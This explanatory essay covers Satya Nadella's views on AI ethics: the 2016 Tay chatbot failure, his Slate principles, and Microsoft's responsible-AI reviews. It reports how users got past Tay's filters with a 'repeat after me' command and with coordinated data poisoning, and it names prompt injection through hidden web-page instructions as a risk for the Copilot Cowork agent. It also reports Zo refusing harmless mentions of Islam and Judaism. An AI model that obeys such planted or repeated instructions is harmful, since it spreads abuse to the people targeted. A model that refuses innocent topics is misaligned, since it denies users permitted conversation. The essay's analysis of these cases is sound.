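# Satya Nadella on AI Ethics and Responsibility

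## The Tay chatbot: how it failed and what Nadella learned from it

Satya Nadella has been chief executive of Microsoft since 2014. He joined the company in 1992, at 25, and was running its cloud computing business when he was promoted to the role, according to a profile in the magazine INTHEBLACK. In early 2016, Microsoft was one of several companies trying to build artificial intelligence that people would use every day. Its main attempt was Cortana, a voice assistant for Windows and phones. Apple, Google and Amazon had similar products, and Redmond Channel Partner (2016), a trade publication, reported that people generally treated them all as novelties because they worked unpredictably.

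Nadella expected chatbots, programs that hold a conversation in text, to replace apps. The best-known early chatbot, Joseph Weizenbaum's Eliza of the 1960s, picked keywords out of a message and rephrased them by fixed rules. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) explains that by 2016 developers could train a bot on huge collections of social media conversation and let it keep adapting as people talked to it. Such a bot could be quick and funny, but it did not understand what it was saying. In September 2016, Nadella told Quartz that generating language properly would take artificial general intelligence, a system with a full grasp of human knowledge, and that developers should start with "baby steps".

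### From XiaoIce to Tay

Microsoft already had a chatbot that worked, XiaoIce, which it had released in China in 2014 for companionship rather than for help with tasks. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* cites press reports of young Chinese people turning to it after a break-up or the loss of a job, and often telling it "I love you". Neff and Nagy explain that XiaoIce searched a store of recorded conversations for exchanges like the one in progress, then ranked the possible answers. Its developers said the store covered 51 percent of common human conversations and that the bot had begun to improve itself through use.

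Microsoft put XiaoIce's audience at about 40 million people. Other figures from 2016 are lower. Neff and Nagy give 20 million registered users, and Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence*, gives 15 million people on the social network Weibo. These figures may well measure different things.

Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft Research, explained the reasoning behind an American version in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). XiaoIce had gone well, and the company wondered whether such a bot would captivate people in "a radically different cultural environment". Microsoft built Tay to find out, aiming it at Americans aged 18 to 24 and giving it the slang and emoji of a teenage girl. The developers drew its language from anonymised public data and from lines written by a staff that included improvisational comedians.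 Tay could tell horoscopes, play games and comment on selfies. Before the release, the Microsoft researcher Kati London said, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets."

Lee also said the preparations included a lot of filtering, user studies with diverse groups, and stress tests. He said the tests were meant to make talking to Tay "a positive experience", which is a different aim from finding out what a hostile stranger could do with it.

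### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay went live on Twitter and the messaging apps GroupMe and Kik on 23 March 2016. The first few hours brought banter and weak jokes. Then someone on 4chan, an anonymous message board with a long history of organised pranks, posted a link to the account and urged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). Users of a similar board, 8chan, joined in.

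Users could easily make Tay post offensive remarks by writing "repeat after me", because it would post whatever came next. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* follows one user who first tried to coax an antisemitic remark out of Tay through ordinary conversation. Tay declined to comment on such things, but made the remark when the user switched to the repeating game. The game bypassed what protection Tay had. Microsoft sources told BuzzFeed News that the bot had filters for vulgarity, and on a few sensitive subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police, it gave safe, canned replies.

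The picture function, which let Tay circle a face in a photograph and write a caption over it, had the same weakness. It was harmless until someone sent Tay a photograph of Hitler.

Users had not dictated some of Tay's offensive replies. When one user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied with a garbled sentence that mentioned Hitler. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* discusses another case, in which someone asked Tay whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay denied that it had.

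*A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas case study from Ethics Unwrapped, recounts that Microsoft began deleting the worst tweets but that this was not enough. Tay was posting too fast for deletions to keep up, at roughly a hundred tweets a minute. It sent about 93,000 tweets by Neff and Nagy's count and more than 95,000 by IEEE Spectrum's, nearly all of them in the 16 hours or so before Microsoft took it offline.

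Tay came back online a week later, on 30 March. Microsoft said it had released the bot inadvertently during testing. Tay posted about smoking cannabis and then got stuck in a loop, apparently without attackers causing it, telling itself several times a second to take a rest. The messages appeared in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took the bot down again and made the account private.

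### The dispute over the cause

Microsoft's first public explanation, on 24 March, blamed users. *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes a spokesperson who told eWeek there had been "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Lee apologised the next day, writing that the company was "deeply sorry" and that a coordinated attack had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay", though he did not say what the vulnerability was. He said the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing it and said Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent.

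Many reporters assumed that Tay had learned to be abusive. BuzzFeed News wrote that the abuse had become part of Tay's AI until the bot produced it on its own. The BBC's *Tay* interpreted Microsoft's apology to mean that the bot's views came from nurture, not nature. Walker (2016), writing in the magazine Reason on the day of the shutdown, gave two explanations: Tay learned from its conversations, and the repeat function was "a poorly conceived piece of programming".

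One blogger with a background in corporate software went through the tweets and 4chan threads that week and blamed the failure almost entirely on the repeat function. The blogger thought a developer had written "repeat after me" by hand as a fixed rule, perhaps for early testing, and that ordinary quality checks should have caught it before launch. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since 4chan users had provoked Tay for almost six hours without doing much damage when someone stumbled on the command. Another user posted instructions within five minutes. The blogger first assumed that the dictated phrases then entered Tay's vocabulary and spread, but withdrew the claim after finding no examples. The blogger also admits to never having seen Tay's code.

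The disagreement matters because the two explanations call for different remedies. If a leftover rule did the damage, the fix is to delete the rule and test more carefully, and we can learn little about machine learning from Tay. If users did retrain the bot in an afternoon, any system that learns from the public has a weakness that those fixes won't remove.

The public record shows that the repeat function produced many of the worst tweets, but not all of them. Nobody outside Microsoft can say where the undictated replies came from. IEEE Spectrum presents the Gervais answer as language that Tay had picked up from its abusers. The blogger read it as the kind of nonsense that any text generator of the period produced when it joined words from a large collection. Either could be true, and deciding between them would require Tay's code and logs, which Lee's post did not include. The comparison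 with China does not help much either, because although XiaoIce used related technology without a comparable scandal, the language, platforms and users were all different.

Microsoft has since leaned towards the learning explanation. Its *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, made with the research organisation MITRE and 11 others. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reported that the company had drawn on its experience with Tay. The catalogue's *Case Studies Page* calls the incident "Tay Poisoning" and says that users corrupted the training data by coordinating to exploit the feedback loop. The entry cites only Lee's apology and the IEEE Spectrum article, so it adds no new evidence, though Microsoft's staff may have known more than they cited.

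The game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of online abuse, argued that anyone building a product in 2016 should ask how people could use it to hurt someone. In MIT Technology Review's *How to fix Microsoft's offensive chatbot using tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), an improviser pointed out that to be safer, a bot only has to notice when someone is messing with it, not understand the world. The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson wrote in *Bot authoring is not tool building* (2016) that Microsoft "certainly should have known better", since the state of the art was already higher, but she gave the company credit for taking responsibility for the mistake.

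Lee also argued in his apology that nobody can predict every misuse, so to do AI right one has to "iterate with many people and often in public forums". He had a point, since some faults only appear when thousands of strangers use a system at once. But the repeat function was not obviously one of them. A dozen testers told to embarrass the company would probably have found it within a day, in private, without exposing Twitter users to the results.

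### Nadella's account

Nadella spoke about Tay at Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference, on 30 March, hours after the bot's accidental return. His keynote mostly promoted bots. Fortune (2016) reported that the audience laughed when he said technology should bring out "the best of humanity, not the worst". He then said of Tay that "we quickly realized that it was not up to this mark", according to the official transcript, *Satya Nadella and Terry Myerson* (2016). He said Microsoft was "back to the drawing board" and would keep running its Chinese and Japanese bots to learn why they worked differently. GamesBeat's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella dances around controversies, but doesn't challenge any head on* noted that he did not apologise again.

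Microsoft kept its strategy after Tay failed. In the same speech, Nadella committed the company to what it called "Conversations as a Platform", in which bots would replace apps, as Bass (2016) reported in *Microsoft committed to talking products*. In an interview earlier that month, which appears in NDTV's *Why A Chatbot Creeped Out Microsoft's AI-Focused CEO* (2016), he had cited Tay as an example of adding emotional intelligence to software, but said he did not want this to go so far that it replaced human contact. He wanted "the human to be in the loop", which was impossible with a bot that posted a hundred times a minute.

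Nadella gave his fullest account in the Quartz interview in late September, three months after his Slate essay set out six principles for AI. He said one of his biggest lessons from Tay was that AI has to withstand attack. Engineers already built software to survive denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a website with traffic until it fails. He said they now had to prepare for a similar problem he called a "corpus attack", in which someone pollutes the body of text a system learns from so that it will "pick up the wrong thing".

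The idea describes a real danger for any system that trains on what strangers type, but it is less clear that it describes Tay. A bot that posts a sentence because someone told it to repeat that sentence has not learned anything, and this can happen even if its training data is clean. Nadella took his general lesson from the part of the story with the weakest public evidence. In 2018 he was still presenting the problem as one of models that "learn from the corpus of human data available", according to ITPro's *Satya Nadella*.

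He also defended Tay to Quartz as a prototype, "a research project, not a product effort", and nothing like the launch of Windows 10. He said the media no longer saw any difference between a prototype and a released product. Some of the record supports him. Vanian's launch-day report described Microsoft's chatbots as research projects that might never become products, and Lee had said earlier in March that the company was not ready to put XiaoIce's techniques into Cortana, its main assistant.

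But to people on Twitter, Tay looked very much like a product. Its official website, which Snopes' *The saga of Twitter bot Tay* (2016) quotes, mentioned research but also promised a bot "designed to engage and entertain people where they connect with each other online". It named a target age group, as a marketing plan would. Lee's apology says that Microsoft created Tay "for entertainment purposes" and chose Twitter to reach a massive group of users. Calling Tay a prototype can excuse it for being dull or confused, but does little for the people it abused, who had not signed up for an experiment.

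Nadella partly conceded this in the same answer. He said that if you release something publicly, "there's no denying that's going to be out there". He also asked what quality assurance should mean for a system that learns, and whether to launch on a public corpus or "in a different corpus first and watch". Although he left this as a question, it is the most practical thing he said about Tay, because it gives a product team a decision to make before a release.

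USA Today reported in February 2017 that Nadella had sent the Tay team a supportive email after the shutdown, encouraging them to keep going. That October, at the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*, he said the episode had influenced Microsoft's design principles and that "we have to take accountability", as Shepherd reports in *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*. Accountability here meant foreseeing attacks and testing whether an AI system stays under control. In 2016 he had talked mainly about attackers and the media, but now he talked about the designers' responsibilities, roughly as Lee had at the start.

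### Zo

Microsoft never brought Tay back, although it had planned to. In December 2016 it released a successor called Zo, first on Kik and later on larger networks. That order is at least consistent with Nadella's idea of starting somewhere smaller and watching what happens.

The main change was that Microsoft designed Zo to shut down conversations on contentious subjects, including politics and religion. If the user kept pressing, Zo insulted them and left the chat.

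This made Zo harder to exploit, but because the filter reacted to words, it blocked innocent remarks as well as insults. The journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin, writing for Quartz in 2018, found that Zo refused any mention of the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, friendly or not, but would discuss Christianity. Zo therefore treated Muslim and Jewish teenagers who brought up their own religion the same way it treated trolls. The filter also did not reliably stop offensive output. In July 2017 Zo made a derogatory remark about the Qur'an to a BuzzFeed News reporter during a conversation about health care. Microsoft shut Zo down in stages during 2019.

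## The principles in the Slate essay and Hit Refresh

Nadella published his first long statement on the ethics of AI, "The Partnership of the Future", in the online magazine Slate on 28 June 2016, between Tay's shutdown and Zo's release. The essay was part of Future Tense, a series that Slate ran with Arizona State University and the think tank New America, according to ASU News' *In the news* (2016).

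People were already arguing about whether AI could threaten humanity. That same week, the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned of an arms race in autonomous weapons, as Boyle (2016) noted in *Microsoft's CEO lays out his 10 Laws of AI*. Nadella wrote that the useful debate was about "the values instilled in the people and institutions creating this technology", not about good and evil machines. Dice's *Microsoft CEO* (2016) identified that quoted line as his central claim. Nadella also cited the journalist John Markoff in a passage that Mark Coppock of OnMSFT reprinted. Markoff had argued that the best way to answer questions about control is to understand the values of the people building the systems.

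The next day, at the Aspen Ideas Festival, Walter Isaacson opened by asking Nadella whether AI would eliminate jobs. Huddleston and Murray (2016), in *CEO Daily*, quote his answer: "The real thing we need are guidelines for the creators of AI."

Framing the problem this way makes somebody responsible for what a machine does. But good values aren't enough. Tay's developers wanted a friendly bot, but they lacked a test that would have caught the repeat function.

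### Six requirements for AI

Nadella listed six requirements, which MSPoweruser's *Satya Nadella shares his thoughts on the future of artificial intelligence* reproduces in full. He offered them as goals for industry and society to debate, and gave each a few sentences at most.

Nadella's first principle was that AI must assist humanity and respect human autonomy. His example was the "co-bot", a robot that works alongside people and does dangerous jobs such as mining. A designer who followed this principle would build machines that support people's work and that their operators can overrule. But a robot that takes over dangerous work may also cost miners their wages, and Nadella did not explain whether that still counts as assistance.

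On transparency, Nadella wrote that people should know how the technology works and what its rules are. He wanted "intelligible machines" because they would hold a lot of information about us. At a minimum, a designer would have to tell people what data a system uses and how it reaches a result. The day after the essay appeared, MIT Technology Review described what looks like a breach of this principle in Wisconsin, where people were fighting over the secrecy of a program that predicted whether criminals would reoffend and helped determine their jail terms.

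Publishing the program might settle a case like that, but it would help much less with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical settings that nobody can read as rules. ArtsJournal's *Sure Artificially Intelligent Machines Will Learn* reprints part of a magazine column that mentioned Nadella's demand alongside the complaint that decisions made by machine learning are "by definition, unknowable". Nadella did not specify how much explanation is enough or who is entitled to it.

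Nadella also wrote that AI must maximise efficiency without destroying people's dignity. Under this principle, he mostly argued that technology should preserve cultural commitments and that a wider range of people should help design it. Microsoft's chatbot Zo arguably broke this rule later by treating religions unequally. Nadella did not define dignity, so his wording does not settle whether an employer who tracks warehouse staff by the second violates it.

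The same requirement includes the sentence "The tech industry should not dictate the values and virtues of this future." This is awkward in a list of values written by the head of one of the industry's largest companies. In Nadella's defence, he had already called for a broad dialogue, "not just in one company", in his March speech at Build, which HuffPost covered in *Society Needs To Decide Where Tech Is Taking Us, Microsoft CEO Says*. But he gave outsiders no power beyond taking part in the discussion, so Microsoft could have carried on as before even if the public had rejected half of his list.

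Nadella wrote that designers should protect privacy by securing personal and group information "in ways that earn trust". Including groups was sensible, because a system can expose something about a religious minority or a neighbourhood without naming anyone. A leak or a hidden use of personal data would breach this principle. But Nadella set no limit on how much data a company may collect, which is the harder question for a business whose products learn from data. Trust is also a weak test, because people can trust a service that misuses their information as long as they don't find out.

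The requirement most relevant to Tay was algorithmic accountability. The essay said that people must be able to undo unintended harm, and that designers must plan for the unexpected as well as the expected. In practice, a team would need records of what the system did, a way to stop or reverse it, and a person with the authority to do so. Tay only partly met this requirement, because Microsoft could delete the tweets and switch off the bot, but people had already read them.

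Nadella did not say who decides that harm has occurred, who compensates the victims, or what should happen if a company foresaw the harm and went ahead anyway. In the Quartz interview that September, he extended the idea to include Microsoft's accountability for its own algorithms. He also asked what algorithmic accountability could mean for a deep neural network, but did not answer. The title of Deborah Johnson's *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2022) suggests that people were still working that out six years later.

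Finally, Nadella said that AI must guard against bias. He asked for "representative research" so that nobody could use the wrong heuristics, or rules of thumb, to discriminate. A designer would have to check that the data and tests cover the people the system will affect. A company that tested a face-recognition tool on only one ethnic group would violate this principle. But representative data can still produce unfair results. If an employer has favoured men for decades, a system trained on an accurate record of its hiring will learn to favour men.

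MIT Technology Review objected that Nadella was treating existing problems as future ones. Studies from the US Federal Trade Commission had already found signs of racial and economic bias in online advertising. The day the magazine published its article, the American Civil Liberties Union sued the US government on behalf of researchers who wanted to look for discrimination in online job and housing ads. The magazine suggested starting with the "dumb" software already in use. This was good advice, and following it would have quickly shown whether the principles could change anything.

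### Requirements for people, and the comparison with Asimov

Nadella also listed what people would need: empathy, education, creativity, and judgment and accountability. According to TechSmart (2016), he said children must have these to stay "relevant". Most are advice rather than duties, since a person does nothing wrong by lacking creativity, for example. Accountability is different because people who keep it remain responsible for a decision even when they have handed the work to a machine.

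Boyle counted four requirements for people and six for AI and called them Nadella's "10 Laws of AI", after the Three Laws of Robotics that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov devised in the 1940s. Nadella cited Asimov's laws in the essay. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft CEO's 10 Laws for AI (and humans, too)*, they require that a robot not harm people or let them come to harm, that it obey human orders, and that it protect itself.

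Nadella's requirements bind the people who build the machine, unlike Asimov's laws, which bind the robot and require it to understand a situation well enough to apply them. Nadella's approach suited the AI of 2016 much better, since a program that labels photographs has no concept of harm and cannot follow a rule against it.

Unlike Asimov's laws, under which a robot must disobey an order to hurt someone, Nadella's requirements have no order of priority, and they can conflict. In *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms* (Cato Unbound, 2017), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil describes a group in California that wanted an algorithm to decide which reports of a child in danger justified a visit, because it had too few caseworkers to follow up every call. O'Neil argues that designers make ethical choices, often without noticing, when they set an algorithm's goal. In this case they must decide how many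 needless visits to innocent families are acceptable to find one child in time. They could probably improve the predictions by linking more records about each family, but that would reduce the families' privacy. Nadella's list would remind them that efficiency, dignity and privacy all matter, but wouldn't help them choose among the three.

### Bias as a software bug

Suppose Microsoft builds an image-recognition service that is right 99 percent of the time for one group of people and 80 percent for another. If nine in ten test photographs show the first group, overall accuracy is about 97 percent, and a team that looks only at the overall figure may well release the product.

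Nadella's requirement on bias would make the team measure results for the two groups separately, and transparency would make it give customers both figures. Fixing the problem is harder because the team needs more photographs of the badly served group, whose members may not want their faces in a company's database. Reducing bias therefore conflicts with privacy, and the dignity requirement suggests asking these people for permission. Accountability means finding and reversing the decisions that customers based on wrong labels, but Microsoft may not know what those decisions were. Whether the service assists humanity depends on how it is used, since an error that is a nuisance in a holiday album can lock someone out of a bank account if it happens in an identity check.

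Quartz asked Nadella about image recognition, though not about this exact case. He said Microsoft could not know everything developers would do with its services and would not be their "censors". But he said the company was responsible if the service itself was biased, because of missing data or the way Microsoft had designed the network, "like bugs we are accountable for". He added that human engineers still set the parameters, and that Microsoft would retrain the system if somebody found a fault.

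This is probably the most useful thing he said about bias in 2016. It rules out blaming the algorithm as an excuse, and engineers already know to record a bug, assign someone to fix it, and check that it doesn't come back.

Still, bias is harder to spot than most bugs. Users notice when a program crashes, but someone whose photograph gets the wrong label can't tell that this happens more often to people like them. The pattern only shows up across many cases, so a company that waits for somebody to report it may wait a long time. Retraining also doesn't undo decisions that customers have already made. Nadella set no threshold, so it isn't clear whether Microsoft would consider the bug fixed if retraining raised the lower figure from 80 to 90 percent.

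Nadella did suggest one technique. AI systems can attach a level of confidence to each result, and designers could use it to pass doubtful cases to a person, as when a customer service bot hands a conversation to a human agent. This would not catch a service that gives wrong results about one group with high confidence.

Quartz also asked Nadella what had become concrete since he began calling for ethical and accountable machines. He said his first job was to set out principles and make Microsoft's developers conscious of them, as the company had done with user interfaces. He wanted to ask how each product helped people and whether Microsoft had trained it in a way the company could answer for. He wanted a "design sensibility" rather than a "score card". He named no product that Microsoft had changed or held back because of the principles.

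Nadella's reply to the charge of vagueness was that the list was a starting point for debate and a discipline for designers. He has a point, since teams can game a score and a checklist can encourage them to do the minimum. But his two answers don't fit together well. Treating bias as a bug requires some kind of score card, because software teams manage bugs by counting them, and the number still open helps decide whether a product ships.

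He made the comparison with interfaces again at the London launch of *Hit Refresh* in 2017, where Shepherd heard him say, "Just like good user experience, I would claim there is good AI." The comparison is imperfect because the people an AI system misjudges are often not its customers. People who dislike an interface complain or switch to another product, which gives the company a reason to improve it, but a job applicant rejected by a screening program can't switch to another one.

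### The AI chapter of *Hit Refresh*

Nadella's book, which he wrote with Greg Shaw and Jill Tracie Nichols, came out on 26 September 2017 (Kirkus Reviews, *Hit Refresh*). Its chapter on AI, "The Future of Humans and Machines", repeats much of the essay. Nadella again wanted to discuss the values of AI's makers, and complained that "we can't seem to get beyond this utopia/dystopia dichotomy" (quoted in Bekker, 2018, *Nadella*).

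In 2016 Nadella offered the requirements for public debate, but by Bekker's account, he wrote in the book that he was pushing Microsoft's own AI staff to follow them. Day (2017) reports in *Microsoft's Nadella gives some glimpses behind the curtain in 'Hit Refresh'* that he also called for an explicit ethical code built into software and machines, which is closer to Asimov's idea than any of the six requirements. Four months after the book, Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (2018) set out six corporate principles that covered much of the same ground.

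The chapter also groups Microsoft's approach under three broader headings, which Shortform's *Humans and Machines* summarises as augmentation, transparency and inclusivity. Nadella had set similar tests for bots at Build the week after Tay's launch. He wanted them to augment people, deserve trust and treat everyone with respect, according to Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's rogue racist chatbot failed by its own standards*. To explain augmentation, he pointed out that nobody calls aviation "artificial flight".

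One story in the book shows a value changing a product. Founding Fuel's *Building tech as if people mattered* describes a version of Cortana that responded angrily to certain questions until an employee with degrees in literature insisted that it stay calm. She seems to have brought about the change by objecting, without any formal review.

The same reviewer notes that Nadella does not discuss Tay in the book. The omission is strange because Tay's failure had tested the principles he presents there, and he had told Quartz a year earlier that Tay had made the company more grounded in its design principles. The reviewer also found Nadella more worried about governments misusing technology than about companies misusing it, which does not help him answer the objection that an industry leader was writing the industry's rules.

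### Jobs and inequality

Nadella said more about work in the book than in the essay. He accepted that new technology would displace workers and called growth with less inequity "perhaps the most pressing need of our times", according to a Bloomberg report that TechCentral carried. He proposed spreading technology widely, improving schools and retraining people who lose their jobs. In an interview the day before publication, he added that policies could "create the right wages" for the new jobs. He also wanted the big AI companies to work together on research, policy and ethical standards, in an effort more ambitious than the moon landing.

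He still thought that much of the outcome depended on designers. "I believe it's a design choice," he said in London, as Microsoft reported. He gave Bloomberg the example of a project that used computer vision to help blind people. In February 2018, he told the Economic Club of New York that AI could reduce people to something like domesticated cats, "but only if we abdicate", according to Bekker.

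The example of the blind user is good, but it leaves out the difficult case. A designer can build a tool to help ten accountants work faster, and their employer can then keep only five. The tool augments the five who stay, but its designer can't stop the employer from dismissing the others. Shortform contrasts Nadella's optimism with the historian Yuval Noah Harari's view that AI will probably cause a net loss of jobs even where people and machines work together. Harari wants governments to prepare with measures such as a basic income, which don't depend on designers' choices.

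The book includes an equation for economic growth, quoted by Founding Fuel, that multiplies the sum of education and innovation by how intensively people use technology. The equation has no term for how people share the proceeds. Nadella has since warned more specifically that most of the economic gains could go to just a few AI models, Asianet Newsable reported in June 2026.

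## How Microsoft turned principles into reviews and rules

Microsoft drafted its first AI principles in 2016, the year of Nadella's Slate essay, and formally adopted six of them in 2018, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. The same six appear in *The Future Computed*, and they only roughly match Nadella's requirements.

| Slate requirement (2016) | Corporate principle (2018) | What happened to it |
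|---|---|---|
| Assist humanity, respect autonomy | None | Dropped as a separate principle |
| Transparency | Transparency | Kept |
| Efficiency without loss of dignity | Inclusiveness | Reworded, without efficiency or dignity |
| Privacy | Privacy and security | Kept and widened |
| Algorithmic accountability | Accountability | Reworded, without the ability to undo harm |
| Guard against bias | Fairness | Reworded more broadly |
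| None | Reliability and safety | Added |

After Tay, Microsoft could hardly have left reliability and safety out of its 2018 principles. The change to accountability is less welcome. Nadella had wanted people to be able to undo unintended harm. The 2018 principle makes the people who design and deploy a system answerable for it, so a victim knows whom to blame, but it doesn't promise a remedy.

### Aether and the Office of Responsible AI

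Principles this short don't tell an engineer what to do, so Microsoft needed people to interpret them. It first relied on Aether (AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research), an internal committee. Microsoft formed it in 2017 from researchers, engineers and policy staff, with the researcher Eric Horvitz as chair. The committee's working groups studied problems such as bias and sensitive uses. Aether could only advise, and Microsoft's senior leaders made the decisions.

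Nadella's visible role was to back the committee, Aether. On 29 March 2018 he emailed all staff to announce that he was reorganising Microsoft's engineers around cloud computing and AI. He wrote in the same email that Aether brought together senior leaders to draw up internal policies and work out how to respond to specific issues.

In 2019 Microsoft added a permanent staff, the Office of Responsible AI, led by the lawyer Natasha Crampton. The office writes the company-wide rules and runs the review of high-risk uses. According to Microsoft's submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the office can define "restricted uses", which come with limits on development or deployment. The submission also says product teams must notify the office of any "sensitive use", meaning one that could significantly affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights.

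The office's main rulebook is the Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft wrote the first version in 2019 and published the second in June 2022. The 2022 version broke the six principles into 17 goals, each with steps that a team must carry out and document. Under fairness, for example, a team must identify the groups of people its system might serve badly and measure how well it works for each. Nadella's bug comparison depends on this kind of check, but the Standard sets no company-wide limit on how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

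### One product's path through review

Copilot Cowork went through a sensitive-use review in 2026. It is an AI agent that sends emails, schedules meetings and does other tasks inside a customer's Microsoft 365 account. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), a product qualifies for such a review if its use or foreseeable misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft says Cowork qualified because of its agentic capabilities, meaning it acts for the user as well as answering questions.

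In the general process for generative AI, employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and an internal tool uses the answers to assign the relevant requirements. Cowork's developers also worked with the Sensitive Uses team, which belongs to the Office of Responsible AI, and with the AI Red Team, which tests Microsoft's systems by attacking them. The main risks the reviewers listed were that users might bypass the agent's safeguards with prompts, that a stranger might hide instructions in a web page for the agent to read, and that the agent might produce harmful content or make mistakes.

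The developers tested Cowork against these risks and added safeguards. Cowork must get the user's permission before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave it in the original request. It can't open files that the user can't open, and it won't evaluate an individual employee's performance. Microsoft released it to an early-access group in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June.

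The refusal to evaluate employees is a real limit, since many managers would probably like to use the product that way, and it makes the word "dignity" in Nadella's essay somewhat more concrete. The test results are harder to judge because Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks without giving a figure or saying what the resistance was higher than.

It is also unclear who could have stopped the release. Microsoft describes the office as providing "guidance" to product teams, and says that assessment teams check the evidence before release. A Responsible AI Council, led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, is above them. A serious dispute would presumably go to the council or to Nadella. If so, executives who are also responsible for getting products out have the final say, and a reviewer's objection can delay a release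 only if those executives agree.

The office has handled more than 1,900 sensitive-use cases since 2019, including more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30 percent of the recent cases involved agents or similar autonomous tools, and nearly 30 percent were systems Microsoft was building for a particular customer. Over the same 12 months, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for the more general review. Microsoft's earlier report, *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), says that reviews covered every flagship model the company added to its Azure OpenAI Service.

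The AI Red Team ran just over 100 operations in 2025, so most releases probably depend on automated checks or tests by the team that built them. Smith said in May 2023 that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. Microsoft said the total was more than 400 by the end of that year, with over half working full time.

These numbers show that the review process is busy but not how often it changes anything, since a process that approved everything would produce the same totals.

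### Decisions that changed

Horvitz gave the first evidence of a changed decision in April 2018, when he said Microsoft had given up significant sales because of Aether's advice and had written limits on use into other contracts. He didn't name the customers.

A year later, Smith said Microsoft had turned down a California police force that wanted to run a face scan whenever its officers stopped someone. The company refused, he said, because the system had been trained mainly on pictures of white men and would lead officers to hold innocent women and minorities for questioning too often. Microsoft had also declined to put facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country he did not name, but had agreed to supply it to an American prison. The company was evidently judging each use separately, as a sensitive-use review is meant to do.

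In May 2023, Microsoft similarly said it had declined to build and deploy certain AI applications, as Biometric Update reported in *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. All these accounts come from Microsoft itself, and nobody outside the company can verify that it turned down the sales.

The withdrawal of emotion recognition is easier to verify because customers lost a feature they had been using. When Microsoft published the Standard in June 2022, Crampton announced that the company's Azure Face service would stop inferring emotions, age, gender and other attributes from people's faces. She said that experts did not agree on a definition of "emotions" and that the inferences might not hold across regions and groups of people. Microsoft closed the features to new customers at once and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. It kept the technology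 for Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

Crampton also described a failure in Microsoft's speech-to-text technology. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from five companies, including Microsoft, and found nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. Crampton conceded that Microsoft's own testing had not properly covered the variety of ways people speak. The company then brought in a sociolinguist and set out to collect better data. This roughly matched what Nadella had said in 2016, that Microsoft would treat bias as a bug to fix once somebody found it, though in this case outside researchers found it.

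In a smaller, more recent case, while testing MAI-Image-1, an image generator it launched in 2025, Microsoft found that the model sometimes drew children when the user had only asked for "people". Microsoft tightened the filter and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. It chose safety over usefulness to everyone, the kind of choice between principles that Nadella's list had left open.

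### The end of the Ethics and Society team

Microsoft also had a separate Ethics and Society team, which worked directly with designers. One former member said that product staff would look at the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies". The team's job was to show them how, and it had invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help designers imagine how a product might hurt people.

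The team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022 and told the rest on 6 March 2023 that it was eliminating the team, during company-wide layoffs of 10,000 people. Platformer first reported the elimination in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* and obtained a recording of a meeting that followed the October cut.

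In the recording, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, explained the reorganisation by telling the team that the pressure from Scott and Nadella to move OpenAI's newest models into customers' hands quickly was "very very high". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined because "the pressures remain the same". His remarks show how a senior manager understood his instructions, but not what Nadella told him or whether Nadella chose which team to cut.

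Montgomery argued that the work would move into the product teams, and most of the team did transfer to other jobs at Microsoft. This arrangement can work well because an adviser who sits with the engineers hears about a feature before it is finished. But an adviser who reports to a product manager may find it harder to tell that manager to slow down. Fortune (2023) wrote that it was easy to see the final cut as the removal of "bothersome friction". Microsoft replied that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, which it kept.

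The team's last big project suggests some of what the company lost. In 2022 it wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E to turn text into pictures. Testers had found that a prompt with an artist's name and a medium could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists or creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for their name. It could propose these solutions, but it couldn't hold back the launch. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither suggestion before launching the tool in several countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the memo's concerns, so the two sides disagree about whether the changes were enough.

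### Sydney and the test in India

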